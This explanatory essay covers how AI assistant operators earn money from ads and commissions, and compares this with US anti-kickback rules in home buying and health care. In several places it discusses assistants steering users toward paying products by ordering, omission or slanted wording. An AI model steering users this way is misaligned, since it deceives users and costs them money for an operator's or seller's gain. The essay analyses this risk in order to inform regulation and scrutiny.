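# Lessons from anti-kickback and referral-fee rules for AI assistants that earn money from recommendations

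## How AI assistants earn money from recommendations, and how payment can bias an answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use large language models to answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them which laptop to buy, which hotel to book and which insurance to take out. Assistants are expensive to run and many users pay nothing, so some operators (the companies that run assistants) now take money from sellers whose products might interest the user.

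Long before AI assistants existed, estate agents, financial advisers and doctors could earn money from someone other than the person they advised. Legislators have banned such payments in some cases and required disclosure in others, which means the adviser must tell the person advised, or the public, that they earn money from the advice. A referral fee is a payment for sending a customer to a particular seller. Where the law forbids paying for a referral, the fee, or anything else of value given for it, is a kickback.

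Suppose a user asks an assistant for a morning flight to Lisbon, and two flights would suit them equally well. The flights leave from the same airport ten minutes apart and have the same baggage allowance. One costs $200, and the other costs $250 and pays the assistant's operator a 4% commission. If the assistant recommends the second flight and the user buys it, the operator earns $10 and the user pays $50 more than necessary. The assistant can steer the user this way without saying anything false, by listing the more expensive flight first or leaving out the cheaper one. A user who asked the assistant so they wouldn't have to compare flights will probably never find out.

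The operator here has a conflict of interest because it gains from advice that may not be best for the user. It steers if it moves the user towards the $250 flight because that flight pays commission. An operator can have the conflict for years without steering. An assistant can also recommend the flight that pays commission for a good reason, such as better punctuality, and no one can tell from a single recommendation whether punctuality or the commission decided it. The example uses equal flights to rule out such reasons.

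The model earns nothing from recommendations, so the conflict of interest is the operator's. A human adviser on commission usually knows the rate, but a language model has information about a payment only if someone included it in the model's training data or input. The conflict biases the model's advice only if the operator or a supplier changes the model or its input.

### What sellers pay for

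OpenAI launched the largest new business of this kind, advertising in ChatGPT, in the United States on 9 February 2026. Only logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription, would see ads (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Go cost $8 a month (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI shows no ads to accounts that it knows or predicts to belong to under-18s, and it ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics.

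At first, advertisers paid per thousand views. In May OpenAI added payment per click, which it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). It also announced tools that show advertisers whether people who clicked went on to buy something, sign up or become a lead (a potential customer the seller can follow up with). OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also ask the system to look for people likely to make a purchase or take another such step, though one version of this option still charges per click. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by the end of August most campaigns were billed per click or aimed at an outcome.

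The same announcement, on 31 August, reported an annualised advertising revenue run rate of $1 billion and tens of thousands of advertisers. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The assistant had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then.

OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Its August run rate of $1 billion a year is a pace of about $83 million a month, not a sum already earned. If OpenAI never earned faster than that before the end of August, it had taken in at most about $560 million since February, and would need nearly six times the August pace for the rest of the year to reach its 2026 goal. The business grew quickly but was still,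 on these figures, far behind its plan, which is some reason to expect pressure for ad formats that earn more.

OpenAI first tried a different model, a commission on completed sales. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, a "Buy" button inside the chat. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* described a service that was initially for American users buying from Etsy sellers, with Shopify merchants to follow, and for which merchants paid OpenAI a small fee. Press reports put the fee at 4% of the sale. OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI said that the first version had not been flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Sales had also disappointed at least one large partner, Walmart.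 Its conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than when shoppers were sent to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have dropped the fee because the checkout sold poorly, and there is no sign that concern about the conflict of interest led to the decision.

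Shopify, whose software runs online stores for millions of merchants, has since set up a commission for developers of shopping agents, which are assistants that search for products and sometimes complete the purchase. A developer connects its agent to Shopify's catalogue, and Shopify can include promoted products among the results. Shopify's *About Catalogs* described these placements for approved developers in June 2026. The scheme drew wider attention in October, when *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (Manic, 2026) reported a commission of 0.3% that stores can raise.

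According to Shopify's developer guide, *Earn with promoted placements*, the 0.3% is a base rate that Shopify pays. Merchants can add to it through advertising campaigns, and in the guide's sample response the total commission on a running shoe is 1.5%. The developer earns commission if the buyer makes a purchase within seven days of the click, and earns it on every eligible item in the order, not just the product clicked. Products from merchants outside Shopify earn no commission. The merchant-funded part is paid only if the buyer completes the purchase in Shopify's own shopping app or on its website, so the developer has a reason to prefer one place to check out as well as one product. The scheme is still an invitation-only preview, and the rates may change.

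What each arrangement would bring the operator from a user who buys a $100 pair of shoes is simple arithmetic:

| Arrangement | When the operator earns | Income from the $100 sale | Does a dearer product pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advertisement, per click | The user clicks | Up to $3–$5 at the suggested bids, purchase or no purchase | No |
| Instant Checkout, until March 2026 | The user buys inside ChatGPT | $4 at the reported 4% | Yes |
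| Shopify base commission | The user buys within seven days of the click | $0.30 | Yes |
| Shopify commission with a merchant's addition, at the sample rate of 1.5% | The user buys in Shopify's app or on its site | $1.50 | Yes |

Shopify's base rate is so small that an agent would have to bring in $1,000 of sales to earn as much as it would from one $3 click. But the size of the payment matters less for steering recommendations than the difference in payment between products. Here, payments range from nothing for a merchant outside Shopify to five times the base rate for a campaign product.

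Payment per click has a subtler effect. The operator's revenue doesn't depend on whether the user buys the $200 flight or the $250 one, but it does depend on the user clicking, and a user whose question has been completely answered has less reason to click on anything below the answer. An operator that earns its revenue from clicks could let its answers become slightly less decisive on topics where each click earns more, without favoring any particular seller.

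### Operators that refuse the money, or take it elsewhere

AI companies differ on whether to sell advertising in their products. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a series of Super Bowl advertisements ridiculing OpenAI's decision to do so, according to SiliconANGLE. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, according to Fortune, but it did not rule them out for later. According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide on a personal website last reviewed in August, Google does sell advertisements in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in its search engine. The guide also reports that Microsoft sells them in its assistant Copilot, and that the AI search company Perplexity has stopped selling them. Companies can reverse such policies quickly.

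A company can also have a commercial interest without charging merchants. When Instant Checkout launched, Forrester noted that Google's Merchant Center, through which shops list their products, was free to merchants because Google's advertising subsidised it. Perplexity kept its buying feature for paying subscribers. OpenAI shows no advertisements on its Plus, Pro and business plans, and at launch it let Free users turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. The conflict of interest therefore mostly affects the users who pay least.

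### Where payment can enter an answer

A recommendation is the last step of a long process, and money can get in at any point along it.

Payment can first bias an answer during training, when the operator trains the model on large bodies of text and then fine-tunes it on examples and ratings of good answers. An operator could add examples that favour a sponsor. More plausibly, it could compare several versions of a model and keep the one that brings in the most revenue, thereby selecting a model that steers users toward sponsors without anyone having asked for it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users cannot check for this because they see neither the training data nor the fine-tuning.

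Biasing a model through its system prompt takes far less work than doing so through training. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts, and the user normally does not see it. One line telling the model to prefer partner airlines would be enough to make it recommend the $250 flight. The operator can add and delete the line within a day, but unlike a tendency acquired in training, the line is written text that an investigator could ask for.

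The next step is retrieval, when the assistant fetches candidate products from a catalogue or the web. A product that the search does not return cannot appear in the answer, even if the model treats the other products fairly. Abbababa, a small company that supplies product listings to shopping agents, sells an advantage at this step. Stores pay it a 5% commission. Those that subscribe to a higher tier pay a lower commission and get "priority placement", which the company tells them will lead more agents to recommend their products. The agent's developer may not know about this arrangement.

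The most instructive real case concerns ranking. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that product results were "organic and unsponsored" and that the merchant's fee did not affect them, as Fortune (2025) reported. Yet ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, alongside price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller. Merchants had to agree to the fee to enable the feature, so one that paid could outrank one that did not. OpenAI's statement could still be literally true, because the ranking used the feature and not the fee. The rule has an innocent reason, since buying in one step is convenient. But the merchants that offered this convenience were also the ones that paid OpenAI, so neither a user nor a rival merchant could have told whether the rule served convenience or revenue.

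Payment can also affect the wording. An answer may list two products in a fair order but still call one "excellent value" and dwell on the other's faults. To favor the paying product this way, the model needs data on which product pays. Shopify's system can supply this through a data field that gives each promoted product's commission as a percentage. A developer could remove the field before the model reads the results. Shopify's guide instead requires developers to tell users that they may earn a commission, to label promoted products, and to keep the notice out of footers and privacy policies.

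The last way to earn money is to sell advertising in a separate slot beside or below the answer. These ads can sway the user without changing the advice. OpenAI chose this design, and its promise to users depends on keeping the ads separate from the answer.

### How OpenAI selects an advertisement

OpenAI calls the promise answer independence. In its own words, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI adds that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that it always labels advertisements as sponsored and sets them visually apart. Already in February its help centre stated that advertisements ran on separate systems from the chat model, as TechInformed reported. A fuller account appeared in October. In the version given by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the selection goes as follows:

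1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together. It uses these to search an index of advertisements for near matches.
2. A language model trained for this task interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Others apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget, and remove duplicates.
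4. An auction decides which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A final check drops an advertisement that is inappropriate or that arrives too late to display.
6. ChatGPT places the sponsored card below its reply, with a neutral introduction that a different model has written.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model in the second step as an orchestrator that also runs the auctions. According to EconoTimes, the model proposes candidates, but a separate auction tool sets placement and price.

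OpenAI says it matches advertisements to conversations using the current conversation, the text of the advertisement and the page it leads to, and, for users who have personalisation switched on, signals from their wider use of ChatGPT. Advertisers cannot buy exact keywords. Instead, they write a "context hint" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant. *LLM Ads Explained* gives the limit for this hint as 280 characters. Advertisers see total views, clicks and sales, but not the conversations.

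The auction is second-price and weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up. Suppose one airline bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, for a product of 2.0, and another bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3, for a product of 1.5. The first wins despite its lower bid and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = $3 a click. Bids play a larger role here than in OpenAI's first description. In February, the company said it would show the most relevant advertiser first and did not mention bids.

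If OpenAI describes this architecture correctly, the advertising system reads the conversation while ChatGPT is answering but sends nothing to the system that writes the reply. EconoTimes reports that a delay or failure in the advertising system does not hold up the reply, as one would expect if the reply did not depend on that system. This separation would prevent payment from biasing the answer in most of the direct ways, including through the system prompt, provided nobody writes the sponsor's name into the prompt by hand.

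The separation covers the services, models and code that run when a user asks a question, but not the training that shaped the model months earlier. OpenAI, which has an advertising target of $100 billion, controls that training. Answer independence there is a policy that OpenAI has to keep, and outsiders can test it only through the answers. OpenAI says its pilot had no effect on measures of consumer trust, but this does not show that the answers were unbiased, because users who cannot detect steering would go on trusting an assistant that steered them.

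The promise is also limited to ChatGPT's answers. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The business has every reason to use the agent to sell, and the user reaches it with one click from an assistant that OpenAI has promised will not. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had doubted that advertisers would stay content with a labelled box when conversation is what draws people to ChatGPT, and had warned of advertisements inside the answer itself. Sponsored Agents don't go that far, but they do show that advertisers want to be part of the conversation. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday that the difficulty is "what advertising looks like in an advice system", where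 the operator has to please both the user and the advertiser.

OpenAI has also let other companies bring in advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports agreements under which advertisers set budgets and place bids through outside software, while OpenAI's system still controls the ads. This lets more advertisers bid but doesn't change the separation between ads and answers.

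### Commissions earned by the pages an assistant reads

The conflicts of interest described so far are direct, because the operator receives the money. A conflict can also be indirect. When a user asks for the best mattress, an assistant with web search reads reviews and comparison pages, many of which earn a commission on sales made through their links. If a review site puts the mattress with the highest commission at the top, and the assistant summarises what review sites recommend, the bias carries over into the answer even though the operator earned nothing and did not intend it. Abbababa's paid tiers have the same effect through a catalogue.

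A summary can make bias harder for the user to notice. A reader of the original page might see the disclosure that the site earns money from its links. An assistant that condenses five such pages into a paragraph will often omit that disclosure, and five sites that follow the same commissions will look like five independent opinions. Banning operators from taking referral fees would not solve this problem. Operators have to change how their assistants choose and weigh sources, even if, unlike OpenAI, they have no advertisers.

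## Laws that forbid paying for referrals: home buying and health care

Congress banned referral payments in government-funded health care in 1972 and in home buying in 1974. An American mortgage lender that paid for a recommendation could be committing a crime, even if it told the borrower about the payment. Shopify, by contrast, lets developers of shopping agents earn commission on sales as long as they tell the user.

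Few home buyers have a preference among title insurers (which cover flaws in the seller's ownership), and few patients have one among laboratories. The estate agent or doctor chooses, and someone else pays. Companies in such a market do best by winning over the people who refer customers to them, which lawyers call reverse competition, and they tend to pass the cost on in their prices.

### What Section 8 forbids

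In the United States, a house sale and its mortgage become final at the settlement, or closing. The buyer pays for several services in the process, including title insurance, an appraisal and the loan itself. Section 8 of the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA) makes it illegal to give or accept anything of value for referring this business. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the Act from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2011, defines the terms in its *§ 1024.14 Prohibition against kickbacks and unearned fees*. A violation has four broad elements.

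The first is a thing of value, which doesn't have to be money. Discounts, stock, trips, free services and "the opportunity to participate in a money-making program" all count.

A violation also requires an agreement or understanding, but the parties need not write it down or say it aloud. If an agent repeatedly receives gifts that vary with the number of borrowers the agent sends, that pattern is evidence of an agreement.

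A referral is any spoken or written action directed to a person that has the effect of "affirmatively influencing" the choice of a provider whom that person will pay. Requiring a buyer to use a particular provider also counts. The definition depends on the action's effect, so an agent can make a referral without using the word "recommend".

Last, the business must be a settlement service, meaning any service connected with an actual or prospective settlement on a federally related mortgage. Such mortgages include nearly every loan secured by a home for one to four families, but not loans for business purposes.

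Section 8 applies even if the buyer paid no more than they would have otherwise, and its wording doesn't require proof of a corrupt motive. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition against kickbacks and unearned fees*, violators face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and owe the customer three times the charge for the service.

Section 8 has several exceptions. Employers may pay their own staff for referrals, and estate agents may split commissions with each other. Companies may also hold ordinary promotional events, as long as the events aren't a reward for referrals. Most of the litigation is over two other exceptions.

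One exception permits payment for goods or services actually provided. A title company can pay a lawyer for examining a title, but if it pays $900 for work worth $300, the extra $600 is not payment for the work, and investigators may treat it as evidence of a kickback. The parties can't justify the price by the value of the customers the lawyer sends, because the regulation excludes the value of referrals when determining what the work is worth.

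The other covers affiliated businesses, such as an estate agency that owns part of a mortgage broker. Congress allowed these in 1983 on three conditions. The agency must disclose the relationship to the customer, must not require the customer to use the affiliate, and may receive from the arrangement only a return on its ownership share and payments that Section 8 already permits. Here disclosure does help make a referral legal, but only together with the other two conditions.

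### A fair price paid for the wrong reason: PHH v. CFPB

The question in *PHH v. CFPB* was whether Section 8 forbids a company from paying a supplier a fair price for real work when it chose that supplier only because the supplier sends it customers.

PHH was a mortgage lender. Borrowers with small deposits often have to buy mortgage insurance, which repays the lender if they default, and the lender usually picks the insurer. The insurer can buy reinsurance, paying another company to take on part of the risk. The law firm WilmerHale (2016) described an arrangement in which the lender referred borrowers to an insurer that bought its reinsurance from a company affiliated with the lender. HUD had accepted such arrangements in 1997 if the insurer paid no more than the reinsurance was worth.

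The Bureau brought a case against PHH in 2014. An administrative judge recommended that PHH give up about $6 million, according to Mortgage Daily. The Bureau's director, Richard Cordray, overrode the judge and raised the amount to $109 million. Cordray thought an insurer broke the law if it bought reinsurance in return for referrals, whatever price it paid.

Suppose the insurer pays the lender's affiliate $400 for taking on risk that any other reinsurer would have taken for $250. The whole $400 is illegal on Cordray's reading, but on HUD's old reading only the extra $150 is a disguised referral fee, and there would have been no violation if the affiliate had charged $250.

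The federal appeals court in Washington sided with PHH in October 2016. The judges found the question "not a close call" because the exception for services expressly permits payment at a reasonable market price, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Key Consumer Finance Takeaways from the DC Circuit’s PHH Decision* (2016). They also held that the Bureau had denied PHH due process. They left the Bureau free to show that the insurers had overpaid, according to Justia's *PHH Corp. v. CFPB* (2016). The full court reheard the case, mainly to decide whether the Bureau's structure was constitutional. In January 2018 it reinstated the ruling on RESPA, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Rules That CFPB’s View of RESPA Was Wrong* (2018) reported. The Bureau dropped the case later that year.

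The court's reading fits the text better, but it still lets a lender gain from its referrals. By choosing one insurer over another, a lender can get a steady supply of business in return, which is valuable even at the market price. The ruling also makes enforcement depend on a market price, which is hard to establish for a service that companies mostly buy from their own affiliates.

### The 2023 test for comparison sites

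Many borrowers now look for a mortgage on a comparison website, which lenders pay to be on. HUD had addressed an early version of the business in 1996. It allowed lenders to pay a reasonable fee for being listed alongside others, but warned that a system which always put one lender first, when its rates were no better, might be making a referral. The CFPB (2023) turned this warning into a test in an advisory opinion, a document in which an agency explains how it reads existing law. The operator of a comparison site receives an illegal referral fee when:

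1. the site uses or presents information about lenders or other providers in a way that is not neutral;
2. this has the effect of steering the borrower towards particular providers, or otherwise influences the choice; and
3. the operator receives something of value at least partly for doing so.

Ranking lenders from lowest to highest annual percentage rate, or by a factor the borrower has picked, is neutral. An operator that ranks lenders this way may charge them for taking part.

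The simplest of the Bureau's five worked examples is a site that asks for the borrower's location, loan amount and credit score, promises to find the "best match", and then shows the highest bidder. Suppose a borrower wants $400,000 over 30 years. Lender A would charge 6.4% and pays the site $30 for each borrower, while lender B would charge 6.9% and pays $80. The site names B as the best match. The presentation is not neutral, because the site asked for the borrower's details and then ranked the lenders by how much they pay it. The words "best match" also influence the borrower, by implying that the site has analyzed the options and endorses the result. Lender B is paying for that position. If the borrower takes B's loan, the site earns an extra $50 and the borrower pays about $130 more every month.

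B's higher fee is useful evidence here, but the test doesn't require a higher fee. In another example, lenders all pay the same fee and take turns in the top spot. The Bureau would still find a violation, because a borrower who has just typed in their details will assume that the first lender is listed first because it suits them.

The Bureau also said an operator can't defend itself by disclosing that lenders pay for position, or by labelling a lender "sponsored" while displaying it as though it had been ranked on merit. Nor can the operator argue that a complex algorithm produced the ranking, because the Bureau expects operators to know whether their own sites are neutral.

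Even a neutral table doesn't protect an operator that promotes one lender afterwards. In one of the Bureau's examples, the operator texts the borrower that a particular lender would be a good fit. In another, it calls the borrower, says they will be "in good hands", and transfers the call to the first lender to answer an alert.

Industry lawyers objected that the Bureau had left too little room for advertising. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine complained in *CFPB Warns Mortgage Rate Comparison Sites About Anti-Kickback Risks* (2023) that the opinion "all but assumes" that a better position is a referral and not an advertisement. The Bureau distinguishes the two by audience, since a newspaper advertisement addresses everyone and search results answer one person's request. This distinction is sensible, but personalised advertising is hard to classify under it.

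*PHH* poses a more serious problem for the test. A comparison site provides a real service, so its operator could argue that lenders pay only what a listing is worth. In the example of lenders A and B, that argument fails for at least $50 of B's fee, because A gets a listing for $30. If all lenders paid the same and took turns, a regulator would have no cheaper listing for comparison and would have to prove the market price another way.

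### Whether the opinion still stands

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) lists 67 guidance documents that the Bureau withdrew in May 2025, but the opinion on mortgage comparison sites is not on the list. In July 2026 the opinion's web page, the CFPB's *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X); Digital Mortgage Comparison-Shopping Platforms*, carried no notice of withdrawal. The Bureau did withdraw a related circular on steering by comparison tools for consumer financial products in general (CFPB, 2024).

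The opinion's survival may have little practical effect. In the same notice, the Bureau announced that it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require, and it planned to continue reviewing the guidance it had kept.

Withdrawing the opinion would have a limited effect, because the Bureau wrote it as an interpretation of existing law, not as a new rule. Section 8 itself forbids lenders to pay for referrals, and the regulation defines a referral by its influence on the customer, regardless of who or what exerts it. A site that sold its "best match" label to the highest bidder would still be at legal risk. But the regulation does not mention rankings, so without the opinion a court would have to decide afresh when the order of a list amounts to an "action directed to a person". The court could still consult HUD's 1996 statement, which the Bureau continues to apply.

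### How companies get round Section 8

The oldest way around the ban is to present a referral fee as payment for something else. Under a marketing services agreement, a lender pays an estate agency to advertise the lender's loans. The agreement is legal if the agency does the advertising and charges a reasonable price. If the agency does little advertising, or if the fee depends on how many borrowers it sends, the lender is buying referrals. In 2015 the Bureau issued a bulletin that some in the industry took as an effective ban on most such agreements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The Bureau later rescinded the bulletin, and the legality of each agreement once again depends on its details.

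Businesses can also reward referrals through shared ownership. In January 2025, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued the owners of a group of mortgage brokerages for selling shares to estate agents at $450 each. The shares allegedly returned up to 900% a year, or about $4,050 per share. According to the complaint, the owners also tracked how many borrowers each agent sent, used those numbers to help decide who could buy more shares, and spent over $500,000 on sports tickets, food and drink. The owners argued that this was a permitted affiliated business. The law firm Orrick's *Court rules mortgage brokerages’ equity-sharing with real estate agents falls outside RESPA* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground in August 2026. If the allegations are true, the owners often failed to give customers the required disclosure, and the agents received far more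 than a normal return on a share.

A newer way to reward referrals is with customer leads instead of money. Online property companies collect the details of people who want to buy a home, and estate agents value these leads highly. In December 2024 the CFPB sued Rocket Homes, alleging that it gave agents leads, and priority for more of them, in return for steering buyers to its sister company Rocket Mortgage. The CFPB also alleged that Rocket Homes kept agents from telling clients about some products that Rocket Mortgage did not offer. The CFPB dropped the case in February 2025, before any ruling, and cannot sue again on the same claims, according to its *Rocket Homes Real Estate LLC et al*.

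Others have made the same accusation since. In January 2026 three home buyers brought a class action against Rocket Mortgage, according to Real Estate News (2026). The buyers' law firm is also suing Zillow, the property website. The *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Zillow required agents to steer buyers to its lending arm in exchange for leads.

In a case against Veterans United, a lender to military families, a judge held in August 2026 that repeated leads and continued membership of a referral network can be a "thing of value". The lender's affiliated estate agency sends buyers to other agents and takes 35% of their commission. The agency relies on an exception that lets estate agents share fees with each other. The plaintiffs say the lender set up the agency to collect money it could not lawfully take itself, and the judge left that question open,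 as National Mortgage Professional's *Veterans United Fails To Knock Out Core RESPA Theory* (2026) reported.

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs are bringing more RESPA cases as the Bureau pulls back, according to Martinez (2026), *RESPA Cases Are Rising as States Fill CFPB Void*. But private plaintiffs must generally sue within a year, and most of the named borrowers in the Veterans United case had waited too long. They argued that the lender had concealed the steering, but the judge held that failing to disclose it was not enough to extend the deadline. Such a strict deadline is poorly suited to this kind of harm because victims seldom notice it.

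Plaintiffs must also have paid for the service in question. A judge dismissed an earlier version of the Zillow complaint in July 2026 because the sellers' brokers, not the buyers, had paid the disputed fees. Those fees allegedly came to 40% for preferred agents. The judge also dismissed the claims under Washington State's consumer protection law, partly because Zillow's terms disclosed the referral fees, according to Orrick's *Court dismisses RESPA and RICO claims against online real estate platform* (2026). The plaintiffs filed again in August, now alleging that each of them had paid fees directly to Zillow's lender.

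### The Anti-Kickback Statute

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute covers Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes. It forbids anyone from offering, paying, asking for or accepting "remuneration" in return for referring a patient, or for ordering or recommending a product or service that one of these programmes may pay for. Remuneration, like a "thing of value" under RESPA, can take almost any form. The offence is a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The government can also exclude offenders from its health programmes, which would ruin most medical businesses.

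Unlike Section 8, the Anti-Kickback Statute requires intent. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully", which roughly means that the defendant knew the conduct was wrong. Since 2010, prosecutors have not needed to show that the defendant knew of this particular statute. They also do not need to show that a referral followed, because an offer of payment is enough.

Federal appeals courts have held that a payment meant to induce referrals can be illegal even if it also pays for real work. The leading case is *United States v. Greber* (1985). Alvin Greber, a doctor, ran a company that supplied portable heart monitors, and it paid the doctors who ordered them up to $65 a patient for interpreting the results. Greber argued that the doctors had earned the money by doing real work. The appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that a payment is illegal "if one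 purpose of the payment was to induce future referrals". Other federal appeals courts have since adopted this one-purpose test.

In home buying, a fair price for real work protects the payer even if the payer also wants referrals (*PHH*), but in health care the same kind of payment can be criminal if one purpose is to get referrals (*Greber*). Applied strictly, this one-purpose test would threaten much ordinary medical business, since a hospital that hires a surgeon presumably hopes the surgeon will bring in patients.

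To keep the statute workable, the government lists types of payment, called safe harbours, that it won't punish if they meet every condition. To qualify, a consulting contract must be in writing, run for at least a year, and set the method of calculating payment in advance. The payment must be at fair market value and must not take into account the volume or value of referrals. Other safe harbours cover employees' wages, discounts and small investments. A payment that misses a condition loses its guaranteed protection but isn't automatically illegal. Whether it is illegal then depends on intent.

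### Practice Fusion

The statute has been applied to software, notably in the case of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied electronic health records to doctors' practices. Its programs included clinical decision support, prompts that suggest a test or treatment while a doctor is working on a patient's record. Practice Fusion sold drug companies the chance to sponsor these prompts.

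In 2016, Practice Fusion took nearly $1 million from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, to create an alert about pain. Practice Fusion had pitched the deal by estimating how much the extra opioid prescriptions would be worth to Purdue. Purdue's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Court papers called Purdue "Pharma Co. X". In 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to pay this kickback.

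The alert prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain level. It then offered a menu of treatments for a care plan, including extended-release opioids, the type Purdue sold. The US public health agency had advised doctors that same year to start patients on short-acting drugs if they needed opioids at all. Between July 2016 and the spring of 2019, the alert appeared about 230 million times. Prosecutors said that doctors who saw it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. This is weak evidence that the alert affected prescribing, since practices that got it may have differed in other ways.

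Practice Fusion settled in January 2020 for $145 million. It admitted the kickback scheme and paid about $26 million in criminal fines under an agreement that let it avoid trial on two felony charges. The remaining $119 million or so settled civil claims, including some over similar deals with other drug companies and false statements the company made to get its software certified. The Justice Department called it the first criminal case against a supplier of health records software.

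The Anti-Kickback Statute covers payment for recommending a product as well as for ordering it, so it applied to Practice Fusion even though the company treated no patients and wrote no prescriptions, and the doctors who followed its prompts earned nothing from them. The doctors could not tell that a drug company's marketers had helped write what looked like clinical advice. Investigators could prove the purpose because employees had described it in sales pitches and emails. Their case would have been much weaker with the alert alone.

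### Fees for a place in a doctor directory

Health authorities do not treat every payment for online visibility as a kickback. In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services considered a request for an advisory opinion from a company whose website lets patients look for doctors and book appointments. The company wanted to charge doctors for each click or new booking, including bookings by Medicare patients, and it also sold sponsored listings. In health care, an advisory opinion protects only the company that asks for it.

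The inspector general accepted that such fees could fall under the statute. They also did not qualify for the safe harbour for referral services, which requires every participant to pay the same amount, based only on the cost of running the service. Even so, the office promised not to take action, because it saw little risk of abuse. The company wasn't a health care provider, so patients would not trust its listings as much as a doctor's advice. It set its fees in advance at fair market value, and it did not aim its advertising at patients in government programmes.

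These reasons differ from the mortgage test, in which the CFPB mainly asks whether the ranking is neutral and would look closely at any fee for a better position. The inspector general gave more weight to who was making the recommendation and whom they were trying to reach. The argument that patients trust a website less than a doctor was reasonable for a directory, but it weakens as software begins to give advice that people trust, as Practice Fusion's prompts already did.

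### The Stark law needs no intent

Congress added a second health care ban in 1989, named after its sponsor, Representative Pete Stark. It applies when a doctor or a doctor's close relative has a financial relationship with a laboratory, hospital or other supplier, whether through a share in the business or a contract. The doctor may not refer Medicare patients there for listed services, such as blood tests, scans and hospital care, and the supplier may not bill Medicare for services referred this way.

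An arrangement that fits none of the Stark Law's exceptions is illegal, and the supplier has to repay the money even if everyone acted in good faith and every patient needed the treatment. Under the Anti-Kickback Statute, an arrangement outside the safe harbours may still be legal. But the Stark Law is narrower, since it applies only to doctors' referrals, and it carries no prison sentence.

Tuomey, a hospital in South Carolina, feared losing outpatient surgery to a rival, so it gave 19 specialists part-time contracts whose pay rose with the number of procedures they did there. A jury found that the hospital had submitted 21,730 claims, worth about $39 million, in breach of the Stark law. Because the hospital had acted knowingly, it was also liable under a separate law against defrauding the government, and the judgment came to $237 million. The hospital eventually settled for about $72 million.

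### Evasion and proof in health care

The methods of evasion resemble those in home buying. Drug companies pay doctors to give talks about their products, which is legal if the talks are real. Novartis paid $678 million in 2020 to settle a case in which the government said many of these talks were little more than expensive dinners. Companies now have to report most payments to doctors publicly. Common ownership is another method found in both fields. Some surgeons own shares in companies that sell the implants they put into their patients, and the inspector general warned in 2013 that such companies are "inherently suspect".

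The government is more likely to discover evasion in health care than in housing. A kickback can turn a bill to Medicare into a false claim on the government, for which the offender owes triple damages and a penalty of many thousands of dollars per claim. An employee who reports the scheme by filing suit can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. A whistleblower in a drug company's sales department may also have seen or written internal emails about the scheme, evidence that a home buyer who suspects steering has no access to.

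Courts disagree, however, about how closely the kickback and the bill must be connected. Congress provided in 2010 that a claim is false if it includes items or services "resulting from" a kickback. Suppose a surgeon takes money from an implant maker and then orders 100 of its implants, 80 of which the surgeon would have ordered anyway. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2018 that the government need only show that the patient was exposed to the tainted referral, so all 100 claims could be false. Appeals courts in St. Louis, Cincinnati and Boston ruled between 2022 and February 2025 that the government must prove the surgeon would have chosen differently without the kickback, which makes only 20 claims false.

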